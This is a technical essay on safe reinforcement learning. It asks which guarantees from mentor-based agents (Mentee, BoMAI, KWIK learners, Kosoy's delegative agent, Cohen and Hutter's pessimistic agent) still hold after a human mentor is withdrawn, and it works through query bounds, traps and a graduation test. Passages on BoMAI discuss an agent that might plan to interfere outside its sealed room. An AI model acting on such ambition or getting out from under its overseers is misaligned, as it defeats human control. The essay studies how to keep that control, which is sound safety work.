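# Which safety guarantees survive when a mentor is withdrawn after a probation period

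## Mentors, withdrawal and the ways of counting queries

An agent that learns by trial and error can do lasting damage before it learns what its actions lead to. One remedy in the theory of safe learning is a mentor, a trusted person or a program known to act safely, who chooses an action for the agent when it asks. Some papers call the mentor a demonstrator, an advisor or an expert. Researchers have proved that several agents with mentors will eventually perform as well as the mentor, or that they will avoid certain accidents. Most of these proofs assume that the mentor is always available, although the agent asks less and less often. Whoever pays for the mentor's time will eventually want to withdraw the mentor, and it is then unclear which parts of the proofs still apply.

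*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) tests an agent called Mentee, which has one mentor, on a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares hold dispensers that usually give a reward of 1. Others hold traps, and an agent that enters one gets a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. Across 20 simulated runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor did. It also outperformed three rival agents, which explored on their own until they fell into traps. On average, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

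If the mentor is withdrawn after step 1,000, the agent gets no more answers and stops learning from them, since Mentee updates its estimate of the mentor's policy (the mentor's rule for choosing actions) only on steps where the mentor acted. At the edge of a region it has never seen, where it might have handed control to the mentor, the agent must now choose the action itself.

A query is one occasion on which the agent asks and the mentor chooses or reveals the action. Probation is the period in which the agent can query the mentor, and withdrawal is the moment after which queries go unanswered, though the agent keeps acting. The agent's fallback is what it does after withdrawal at a step where it would have queried. It may stop, take some default action, or act on its best guess. The query probability, θ_t, is the chance that the agent queries at step t, given everything that has happened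 so far. The symbol comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that plans for the worst case. Other papers use other letters.

### Eventually, always, or up to a date

Mentee's performance theorem is a limit guarantee. For any positive margin, there is with probability 1 a step after which Mentee's expected future reward never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. The theorem gives no way to calculate that step, so withdrawal at step 10,000, or even step ten billion, may come before it. The comparison at each step starts from the agent's current situation, so a Mentee that has entered a trap still meets the standard if the mentor could do no better from inside the same trap. Cohen and colleagues explicitly claim safe exploration but not overall safety, since Mentee may still reach a state of destruction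 on a step where it chooses its own action.

An all-time guarantee is a single probability bound that covers every step of the agent's life. Cohen and Hutter prove one for their pessimistic agent. With high probability, the agent never causes, by its own choice, an event of a given kind that has never happened before, and designers can push that probability towards 1 by making the agent more pessimistic. This is the most promising kind of guarantee to carry over because it includes the steps after the mentor is withdrawn. But in the proof, the agent can hand over to the mentor when all its own options look bad.

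A horizon guarantee covers the first T steps, for a T fixed beforehand, and usually loosens as T grows. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives such a bound on its agent's regret. Regret is how far an agent's result falls short of a reference policy's, and the reference policy here is the best of the agent's mentors. The bound grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). If the mentor is withdrawn after step T, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor was present for every step it covers, but it does not cover any later steps.

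*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) contains more than one kind of guarantee for an agent that copies its mentor. The paper has an all-time bound on the chance that the mentor's true policy ever drops out of the agent's leading hypotheses, and a horizon bound on the chance of events that would have been unlikely with the mentor in charge. Cohen and Hutter write of a performance theorem of their own, "Ideally, we would have finite bounds instead of merely asymptotic results." They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in fully general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error.

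### The ladder of query bounds

Bounds on the number of queries vary just as much. From weakest to strongest:

1. A sublinear total. The share of steps on which the agent queries falls to zero, though the number of queries may grow without limit.
2. A query probability that tends to zero. For any threshold, θ_t eventually stays below it.
3. Summable powers. Raise θ_t to some fixed power, add up the results over all steps, and the sum is finite. Squares make a stronger condition than cubes, because cubing shrinks a probability more.
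4. A finite expected total. The θ_t add up to a finite sum on average, which is the same as a finite expected number of queries over the agent's life.
5. A fixed maximum. The agent never makes more than N queries, for an N known in advance. If it ever makes the Nth, the mentor can leave at once.

Each condition implies the ones before it. A vanishing θ_t therefore implies a sublinear total, but not the reverse. An agent that queries with certainty at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes only about √T queries by step T, yet its θ_t keeps returning to 1. If its mentor is withdrawn after step 10,000, the agent will next try to query at step 10,201. An expected total of B also gives a probabilistic bound on the actual total, since the chance of 100B or more queries is at most 1%.

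Mentee's theorem establishes only that its query probability tends to zero with probability 1. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which has a stronger guarantee that the squares of its query probabilities have a finite expected sum. For the copying agent, the cubes of the query probabilities are summable. The Golden Handcuffs agent defers to its mentor both for safety and to explore. The expected total of its safety deferrals is finite, while that of its exploratory deferrals keeps growing.

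BoMAI's proof is worth following, because the reason its queries become rare is also the reason nobody can schedule them. BoMAI works in a sealed room with an operator, and its life consists of episodes. Before each episode it computes how much it expects to learn from letting the mentor run the whole episode. "Learn" has an exact meaning: BoMAI spreads probability over hypotheses about the world and about the mentor's policy, and the information gain measures how far those probabilities move. The chance p of a query is a constant η times the expected gain, capped at 1. So the gain BoMAI can expect from the coming episode is at least p times p/η, the chance of querying times the gain from querying. Squares of p therefore count information. But BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the entropy of its prior probabilities, and it cannot gain more information than it lacked. The sum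 of squares must stay finite. In the extended version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the bound explicitly:

expected sum of p² ≤ η × (entropy of the prior) / (w(mentor) × w(world))

Here w(mentor) and w(world) are the prior probabilities that BoMAI assigns to the mentor's true policy and to the true environment. Both must be above zero, which means that the true policy and the true environment are among BoMAI's hypotheses. This assumption is known as realizability.

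Mentee uses the same idea but has no episodes. At each step it considers bursts of mentoring of every length and makes a new random draw to decide whether to hand over to the mentor. To get the information from a burst of m steps, it has to hand over m times in a row, and the probability of that is about the mth power of the query probability. The proof therefore takes the part of the query probability that belongs to bursts of length m and bounds the sum of its (m+1)th powers, which means squares for single steps, cubes for pairs, and so on. Because no single power covers all lengths, the proof shows only that the total query probability tends to zero.

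Cohen and colleagues say the BoMAI bound "essentially" means that p falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. That holds if p declines smoothly, but it need not hold if p has spikes. Suppose p equals 1/k at episode 2^k and zero at all others. The squares add up to about 1.64, well within the theorem's bound, yet at episode 1,048,576 the agent queries with probability 5%, about fifty times 1/√i. An agent that queries when it meets something new may well behave like this, going many episodes without a query and then suddenly needing one.

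### Three schedules in numbers

Fixed schedules show how much the ways of counting queries differ. At each step t, the agent queries independently with the probability given in the left column.

| θ_t | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Expected queries by step 1,000 | Expected queries by step 1,000,000 | Chance of any query after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | infinite | 2.61 | 62 | 1,999 | 1 |
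| 1/t | 1.64 | 1.20 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1 |
| 1/t² | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

With θ_t = 1/√t, the sum of the cubes converges to about 2.6, but the number of queries keeps growing, reaching about 2√T by step T. If the mentor is withdrawn at step 1,000, the agent will try to query it about 26 times in the next thousand steps.

A schedule that queries the mentor with probability 1/t at step t has summable squares, so it would satisfy a bound like BoMAI's. On average, about 2.3 queries (the natural logarithm of 10) fall between any step and ten times that step. The chance that such a stretch passes without a query is exactly one in ten, wherever it starts. After a probation of N steps, there is an even chance that the first missed query comes within the next N steps. A longer probation therefore lengthens the typical wait in proportion, but it never stops queries from being missed.

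Of the query schedules considered here, only 1/t² allows the mentor to be withdrawn permanently with little chance of a later query. The chance of any query after step N is 1/(N + 1), which is about 0.001 after a probation of 1,000 steps and about one in a million after a million steps.

The same arithmetic bounds the expected number of queries whenever some power of θ_t has a finite sum. If the squares of θ_t sum to at most S, the expected number of queries by step T is at most √(S × T). If the cubes sum to at most S, the bound is ∛(S × T²). Both bounds follow from Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for comparing sums of powers. Both grow without limit as T increases, so they limit the total by a given step but not over a lifetime.

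### Why nobody can recognise the last query

The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a basic result of probability theory, distinguishes schedules that end from schedules that do not. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the chance that any event happens after step N is at most the sum of the remaining probabilities, which goes to zero as N grows. Conversely, if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. Queries are not independent, because an answer changes what the agent asks next, but an extension of the lemma shows that, with probability 1, the queries go on for ever exactly when the θ_t along the actual history have an infinite sum. Knowing that the squares or cubes of the θ_t have a finite sum is not enough to determine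 whether the queries end.

When the remaining sum is small, withdrawal does little harm to any guarantee. This is a deduction from the definitions, not a result from the papers. Suppose the expected number of queries after step T would be δ if the mentor stayed. If the agent is run twice with the same random draws, once with the mentor staying and once with the mentor withdrawn after step T, the two runs are identical until the first query after step T. The chance that there is such a query is at most δ. So whatever holds with probability 99% in the run with the mentor holds with probability at least 99% minus δ in the run without. The expected number of missed queries can still be larger than δ, because an agent that gets no answer when it is first in doubt may be in the same doubt at every later step.

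To use this, someone has to know δ, and a theorem that the agent will make only finitely many queries is not enough to determine it. Suppose two workplaces are identical until step ten million, when a new machine arrives in the second and the agent has to ask about it. Nothing ever changes in the first. The agent makes finitely many queries in both. Suppose also that in both it asks a question at step 500 and then nothing more before step ten million. That question is the agent's last in the first workplace but not in the second, and nobody could tell which workplace this is from the earlier records, because they are identical.

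With the schedule 1/t², the difficulty disappears because the remaining terms can be added up in advance. The designs above do not follow preset schedules because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that explores with probability 1/t may never learn about features of the world that appear at ever longer intervals. Mentee and BoMAI instead query when there is something to learn, so their future query probabilities depend on observations they have not yet made.

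BoMAI's explicit bound does not help to set a date for withdrawing the mentor either. Its denominator contains the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which cannot be determined without knowing which hypothesis is true. That probability can also be tiny, so the bound can be enormous. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe multiplies the bound by about 10^30. Even a known bound would limit only the sum of the squared query probabilities, which can be finite while the queries never stop.

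A low current query probability means that BoMAI expects to learn little from the next mentored episode. This is not enough to justify withdrawing the mentor, because it does not show how wrong BoMAI's predictions about such an episode could be. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent cannot determine the factor that connects expected learning to prediction error. In their proof, this factor depends on how low the probability of the truth will ever fall.

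The problem is worse for agents whose prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a result of Cohen and Hutter about such agents' confidence in statements like "all future rewards will be non-negative". Even when the statement is true, the agent's confidence in it can rise more slowly than any computable function. This is because a short program can specify an extremely distant time step. A hypothesis that everything changes at that step is therefore simple, so the agent gives it non-negligible weight, and no earlier observation can refute it. The statement "no further query will ever be needed" has the same form.

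### Dismissal by satisfaction, and what a missed query costs

Both BoMAI papers propose avoiding the problem by disregarding the last query and judging BoMAI by its performance. Once the operators are satisfied with its results, Cohen and colleagues write, "we can dismiss the human mentor", though this gives up any guarantee of continued improvement. Their proofs allow a more detailed analysis, but the papers do not carry it out.

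The theorem that BoMAI comes to match its mentor requires BoMAI to predict correctly what follows from its own actions and what would follow from the mentor's. BoMAI tests the predictions about its own actions in every episode, with or without a mentor. The predictions about the mentor's actions become accurate because BoMAI hands an episode to the mentor whenever it expects to learn something by doing so. After the mentor is withdrawn, nothing corrects these predictions. If the tasks then change, BoMAI can do worse than the mentor would have without detecting it. The guarantee of matching the mentor therefore no longer holds, and the operators keep the level of performance they were satisfied with only as long as the tasks stay much the same.

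BoMAI's safety theorem still holds after the mentor is withdrawn, because its proof covers every policy, including one in which no mentor ever acts again. The theorem concerns ambition, meaning whether BoMAI plans with a model of the world in which interfering outside the sealed room could bring it reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that accurate models of that sort need more memory than the true model, and they penalize memory use. By making the penalty strong enough, the designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models as close to 1 as they like. However, the theorem guarantees this only in the limit, and the operators cannot tell whether the harmless models took over before the mentor left or will do so some time after.

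A missed query removes a safeguard, which need not be a disaster, and how much is lost depends on what the query was for. BoMAI and Mentee query in order to learn. If the fallback is to act on a best guess, a missed query deprives them of a chance to learn, and the step itself may go well or badly, because a best guess is not necessarily cautious. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a familiar action that always yields a reward of 1/2 and an untried one that might yield 1 forever or might yield nothing. For an agent that maximises expected reward, trying the new action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent tries it. On the grid, the new action could be a step into a trap. Other designs call the mentor when the agent's own forecast has turned bad, so a missed query there removes the mentor when the agent most needs help.

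Estimating harm from a count of missed queries also requires the probability that a missed query causes an accident. If that probability is never above 1%, the schedule 1/t gives at most about 0.023 expected accidents between step 1,000 and step 10,000, and as many again by step 100,000. The 1% is hard to justify because a mentor answered every query during probation, so the record contains no missed ones, and the situations that still call for a query after a long probation are likely to be unusual.

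## Learners with finitely many hypotheses: when the last question can be recognised

A learner that starts with a finite list of hypotheses and eliminates at least one with every answer must eventually run out of questions. Anyone who can read the list of remaining hypotheses can tell when that has happened, which nobody could do for BoMAI or Mentee. This is clearest for a learner that only makes predictions. An agent that acts in a world where some mistakes are permanent keeps part of this advantage, but with less certainty, because its evidence is noisy.

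### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a model of prediction usually called KWIK. The learner receives a series of inputs, and for each one it must either predict the output or reply "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction misses the true output by more than a chosen margin. The probability of a failed run and the number of "I don't know" replies must both stay within limits fixed beforehand, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The learner sees the correct output only after it replies "I don't know", so each such reply is a query, and whoever supplies the output acts as the mentor.

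The elimination learner, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm, is one of the simplest KWIK learners. It starts with N hypotheses, each a rule that gives one definite output for every input. For each input, it checks what the surviving rules predict. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If any two disagree, it queries and then deletes every rule that got the answer wrong. Two rules that disagree cannot both be right, so each query deletes at least one. The learner therefore makes at most N − 1 queries in its life, and a fixed maximum like this is the strongest kind of query bound.

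Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless one other regular is there to calm him down. The owner does not know who either of them is. Ten regulars can fill these two roles in 90 ways, so the elimination learner needs at most 89 queries. A learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group of drinkers might need 1,024.

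The maximum limits how many queries the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Suppose three rules are left and they agree on every input for the next million steps. The learner asks nothing during those steps, but this shows only that no input has fallen where the rules differ. It may still need to make two queries, and the first could come at the next input.

Another of Li and colleagues' examples illustrates this with an infinite list of hypotheses. The learner must predict its distance from a hidden point on a plane. The answer to its first query places the point on a circle. The second narrows it down to two places (or one, if the circles only touch), mirror images across the line through the two positions where the learner asked. Every position on that line is equally far from both candidates, so a learner that travels up and down a straight corridor can predict its distance correctly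 for years without knowing which candidate is right. When it first turns a corner, it needs its third and last query.

Once only one rule is left, the elimination learner never queries again, so withdrawing the mentor at that point does not change any later step. The same is true when several rules are left but agree on every input that can still occur.

If the mentor leaves earlier, the outcome depends on feedback. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner can guess wherever it would have replied "I don't know" and make no more mistakes than its query bound. This relies on someone revealing the correct output after each mistake. With three rules left at withdrawal, such a learner makes at most two more mistakes, though that limit offers little protection where a single mistake can be fatal. Without feedback, it can make the same mistake at every later step.

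All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule is on the learner's list. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK when it is not. The limit on queries must still hold in that case, but the answers may be wrong. The elimination learner sees correct outputs only when its remaining rules disagree, so once only one rule is left, no later observation can show that it is false. Keeping the mentor on would not help, since the learner would never ask.

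Noisy answers raise the number of queries, because a single answer no longer refutes a rule. To estimate the bias of a coin to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the KWIK learner replies "I don't know" about 1,060 times and then never does so again. The last query can still be recognised, but there is a 1% chance that the learner's final estimate is off by more than 0.05 and is never corrected.

Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to make many queries. Suppose the rule to be learned is that certain yes/no features must all be present. With 40 features, a learner that is allowed to guess can manage with 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million queries. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) recalls that permitting a limited number of mistakes reduces the number of abstentions for some infinite classes of rules.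 The learner in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) also permits some mistakes. It abstains only if more than three quarters of its remaining ambiguity would be left whichever answer was correct, and it shortens its list only after a mistake, never after an abstention. After the mentor is withdrawn, an agent that stops when in doubt is in a similar position, because it learns nothing by stopping. The learner in the 2026 paper still rarely abstains on inputs drawn from a known distribution, though it may abstain often on inputs that an adversary inserts.

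### Counts and certificates

In reinforcement learning without a mentor, a bound can likewise limit the number of mistakes without determining when they occur. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) introduced the Uniform-PAC bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For every margin at once, it limits the number of episodes in which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by more than that margin. With high probability the agent therefore converges to optimal behaviour, but the bound does not determine when the bad episodes occur. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by having the agent issue a certificate before each episode, which is an upper limit on its expected shortfall in that episode. With high probability every certificate is correct, and only a bounded number exceed any given level.

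If all episodes are the same task, the operators can freeze the agent's policy at the first certificate they find acceptable, and the certificate stays valid. If the episodes differ, as patients do, the next one may have a poor certificate. Dann and colleagues want a human expert to step in when that happens, so the expert cannot be withdrawn. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends making certificates a condition for deployment. But the results cover learning in episodes that each start afresh, so they do not apply to damage that carries over from one episode to the next.

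### Traps, and a mentor who avoids them

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) deals with traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward an agent can collect. In Kosoy's example, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and another leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not initially know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so whatever it does, it will do badly in at least one of them. Kosoy adds that the usual learning algorithms, which explore to guarantee low regret, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

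Her agent can hand a step over to a mentor, whom she calls the advisor. The mentor has to meet two requirements in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that sacrifices long-run value.
- The mentor takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

The second is a low bar. A mentor who dawdles nine times out of ten will do, as long as the dawdling is harmless.

The agent begins with N hypotheses and gives them equal probability. Each is a pair, consisting of a description of how the world responds to actions and a description of how the mentor behaves. In every pair the mentor meets both requirements for the world described. It follows that if a hypothesis gives the mentor any chance of taking an action in some state, that action is safe there, provided the hypothesis is true. The agent can thus judge an action's safety without anyone having to fall into a trap first.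 It proceeds like this:

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. This is known as posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks the planned action against every surviving hypothesis. If all of them give the mentor some chance of taking that action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it queries, and the mentor acts.
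3. It updates its beliefs on what happened, including the mentor's choice if there was one.
4. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. (This η has nothing to do with the constant in BoMAI's bound.) If the hypothesis it was planning with is among those discarded, the agent takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and queries when there is none.

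Without the fourth step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could block a useful action for ever. Discarding also makes the queries informative. When the agent queries because its planned action failed the check, hypotheses with at least η of its belief give the mentor a better than ε chance of taking that action, and others with at least η give none. Whatever the mentor does, the agent can therefore expect to learn some minimum amount. It starts with uncertainty of ln N, and dividing that by the minimum limits the expected number of queries:

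expected queries ≤ ln N / (η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)))

The second logarithm is roughly ε/2.7 when ε is small. BoMAI's queries have no such minimum, so its bound is weaker. With three hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's formula gives about 2,890 queries, while the elimination learner, whose three rules were deterministic, needed two.

### What the bounds leave over

The formula holds for an imaginary version of the problem, used in Kosoy's proof, where a signal stops the agent whenever it is about to discard the true hypothesis. The real agent gets no such signal. Suppose it has two hypotheses left, with equal probability. The true one gives a gauge a 20% chance of dropping after some action, and its rival gives it an 80% chance. If the gauge drops four times in a row, the probability of the true hypothesis falls to 1/257, or about 0.4%. If the discard threshold η is 1%, the agent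 then discards the true hypothesis for good.

Kosoy shows that the chance of this ever happening is at most η(N − 1), averaged over which hypothesis is true. The agent can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses before its list gives out, and each one has a probability below η of being the truth at the moment it goes. Her bound on queries includes this risk. With A for the number of actions and C for a constant that she does not specify, it reads:

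chance of more than K queries ≤ C × [ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) × (1/ε + A)]

As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but ηN does not change. In the example with three hypotheses, the reasoning behind the bound gives a chance of at most 2% + 2,890/K that the agent makes more than K queries. The chance of more than 289,000 queries is therefore at most 3%, but the bound never falls below 2% however large K becomes. If the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, nothing in the proof stops it from querying for ever. Kosoy's agent therefore has no finite bound on total queries that holds with certainty, only one that holds with a probability the designers can raise by lowering η, which also means more queries.

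The same term appears in the regret bound. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, not against the mentor, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward n steps ahead counts γ^n times as much as a reward now, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Averaged over the hypotheses,

regret ≤ C × [ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + A)]

where t measures how costly a recoverable error can be. The first term covers the runs in which the agent discards the truth. The second covers the awkward positions it gets into by changing plans every T steps, the third the reward it loses by following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth the time it spends in the mentor's hands. If the designers choose η and T well, the whole bound shrinks like the fourth root of 1 − γ. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer then cuts the bound on regret to a tenth, while the scale of the query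 bound rises tenfold.

### A graduation test

Kosoy's algorithm does not include a point at which the mentor can leave, but its safety check can be used to find one. The following test is derived here from her definitions and does not appear in her paper.

An action is approved in a state if, under every surviving hypothesis, the mentor has some chance of taking it there. The agent graduates when every state has at least one approved action.

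Graduation is permanent because the agent only ever removes hypotheses, and removing one cannot take approval away from an action. If the true hypothesis is among those that remain, the real mentor has some chance of taking each approved action. By the first requirement, the real mentor never sacrifices long-run value, so an agent that takes only approved actions will never sacrifice it either, even without a mentor to ask. The agent can still fall into a trap if even the best action carries some risk of one, but its choices do not add to that risk.

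Operators can run the test by brute force if the lists of states, actions and hypotheses are short enough. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 hypotheses, the test takes 500,000 look-ups. Operators can skip any state that the agent could not reach by approved actions under any surviving hypothesis. This helps if the hypotheses disagree only about a room the agent can stay out of.

Kosoy's agent needs two changes. It queries the mentor whenever its planned action fails the check, even if another action would pass, so after withdrawal it has to fall back on an approved action instead. The operators should also fix the table of approved actions at graduation. Otherwise the agent might later discard the true hypothesis and then approve an action that leads into a trap. Only after discarding the true hypothesis could it observe something that every remaining hypothesis ruled out. Kosoy's algorithm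 may then do anything, and she mentions returning to the full list of hypotheses as one possibility. With a fixed table, the approved actions would stay the same even then.

The remaining exception is when the agent discarded the true hypothesis before it graduated. The chance of this is at most η(N − 1) across all runs, but it can be higher among the runs that graduate, because discarding the true hypothesis may be what allows an agent to graduate. If the limit across all runs is 2% and only one run in ten graduates during probation, up to 20% of the graduates may have discarded the true hypothesis. The 20% figure is the relevant one for operators who withdraw the mentor from the first agent to graduate.

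*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version of the theory, also allows for corrupt states, in which both the reward signal and the mentor become unreliable. It requires that the mentor never move from a sound state into a corrupt one. The argument for graduation still applies, so approved actions also keep the agent out of corrupt states.

Good performance needs the stronger condition that, in every state, the action each surviving hypothesis recommends is approved. The agent's planned action then always passes the check, so the agent has no reason to query again. Withdrawing the mentor therefore changes nothing, and Kosoy's regret bound still applies. Runs in which the agent has discarded the truth are again an exception, but they add at most another term the size of ηN. Once met, this condition stays met, for the same reason as the first.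 Here the agent should keep its original algorithm, because it can go on learning from the results of its own actions.

### A valve with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent controls a valve. At each step it can turn the valve left, turn it right or leave it alone. The pressure is either normal or high. At normal pressure, turning the valve one way earns a reward of 1 and turning it the other way permanently bursts the pipe. Leaving the valve alone is safe and earns nothing. At high pressure only one action is safe. The agent has three hypotheses.

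| Hypothesis | Safe at normal pressure | Best at normal pressure | Safe at high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | left, leave alone | left | leave alone |
| B | right, leave alone | right | leave alone |
| C | left, leave alone | left | left |

Under each hypothesis, the mentor is equally likely to choose any of the safe actions, and high pressure is equally common under all three. At first, the agent cannot graduate. Leaving the valve alone is approved at normal pressure, but no action is approved at high pressure, because leaving it alone is unsafe under C and every other action is unsafe under both A and B.

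Suppose the pressure is high at the first step. The agent queries, and the mentor leaves the valve alone, which rules out C. Leaving the valve alone is now approved in both states, so the agent graduates and the operators withdraw the mentor. The pipe will never burst, but the agent will never earn anything, because B excludes turning left and A excludes turning right. The mentor would have earned an average of 1/2 per step at normal pressure. The agent has passed the first test but not the stronger one, and it can't learn whether A or B is true, because leaving the valve alone has the same result under both.

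Now suppose the pressure stays normal throughout a probation of a million steps. The agent queries until the mentor turns the valve left, which takes two queries on average and eliminates B. From then on, it turns the valve left itself, earns the full reward at every step and stops querying. Despite this record, it has not graduated, because A and C, which are still equally probable, disagree about high pressure. If the operators withdraw the mentor anyway, the agent will have, by its own estimate, at best an even chance of saving the pipe when the pressure first rises.

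If both kinds of pressure occur during probation and the mentor turns the valve left at least once, only A is left. Both conditions then hold, and the mentor can be withdrawn without loss. The operators can see from the failed test that high pressure has not yet occurred, and they may be able to raise the pressure on purpose while the mentor is still there instead of waiting for it to rise by chance.

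### The price

The lists have to be finite and, for the regret bound to be useful, very short. The bound for a single true hypothesis, rather than an average over all of them, grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1, the unspecified constant set to 1, and the assumption that recoverable errors cause no loss, the horizon must be about 300 billion steps to bring the bound down to 0.1, or some 9,500 years at one decision a second. The graduation test does not depend on this bound, but it does require a list that someone can check to the end. Kosoy also proved in 2017, without giving a rate, that her agent can learn from a countably infinite list, but no one could check such a list one hypothesis at a time.

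Realizability is a stronger assumption here than for the elimination learner, because the list must include a hypothesis that is right about both the world and the mentor. If the list has the right world but wrongly describes the mentor as willing to take some dangerous action, the agent may approve that action. The real mentor must also be safe in every state. Kosoy called a closely related requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it presupposes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, acknowledged in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

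The designers also have to know the discount rate before they start, because they choose η and T based on it. If the operators later want the agent to plan a hundred times further ahead, η should have been about three times smaller from the beginning, and the agent may already have discarded hypotheses that the smaller threshold would have kept. Discounting also means that the regret bound barely constrains what happens in the distant future. With γ = 0.999999, losing all reward after step ten million adds less than 0.005% to regret, so regret can be low even if a disaster happens then. The graduation test avoids this problem because it relies on the mentor's first requirement, which concerns undiscounted long-run value.

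*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) has since dropped the restriction to finitely many states, but its bound on queries is only sublinear.

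## The pessimistic agent: avoiding unprecedented events without a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent works from an infinite list of hypotheses, which may contain every computable world, so nobody can run Kosoy's graduation test on it. Instead, it comes with a guarantee that it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designers need only a limit on how hard it is to compute whether the event has occurred, and do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

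### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent assigns a probability to each of its world-models. A world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward, given the history and the agent's next action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to the same range. At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It takes world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they hold more than a fixed fraction β of its belief. These form the top set.
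2. It finds each policy's worst-case value, meaning the policy's value in whichever top-set model is worst for it. It prefers the policy with the highest worst-case value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent queries.
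4. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always queries. This is a compulsory query.

Suppose a delivery agent can keep to the old road or cross a new bridge, and has four world-models.

| World-model | Belief | Value of the old road | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 15% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 5% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.9, the top set is A, B and C. The old road has a worst-case value of 0.4 and the bridge has 0, so the agent prefers the old road. If it is sure that the mentor would cross the bridge, it may still query. The mentor's lead is 0.5 when the agent draws A and 0.4 when it draws B. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the chance of a query is 18.5%. With β = 0.96, D joins the top set, both options have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent must query.

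### Three results

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Under these assumptions, they prove three results.

The first guarantee is that the agent reaches mentor-level performance in the limit, as Mentee does. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

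The second is that the query probability θ_t tends to zero. This does not imply that the agent makes only "finitely many" queries, although the researcher Rohin Shah summarised the result that way in a comment on Cohen and Hutter's online announcement of the paper. A finite number of queries would be very convenient for anyone planning to withdraw the mentor.

The third is the precedent theorem. An event E is a set of histories, each ending with the action just taken, and E happens when the current history belongs to the set. The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E, except on steps where the mentor chooses the action:

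probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the agent's prior belief in the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. A more complicated event has a smaller c_E and so needs a β closer to 1. The theorem covers actions that immediately complete E. "The agent has just done something that will probably lead to E" is also an event, but it may be much harder to compute than E, in which case the theorem may not cover it.

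The theorem about the pessimistic agent has no training phase, and its agent can query the mentor at any step of its life. The doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) describes the agent as "trained with the help of that mentor", which could wrongly suggest that the mentor may leave once training is over.

### The twin environment

The proof relies on a hypothetical environment μ_E, which behaves exactly like the true environment μ until the event E happens. From then on, μ_E gives zero reward at every step.

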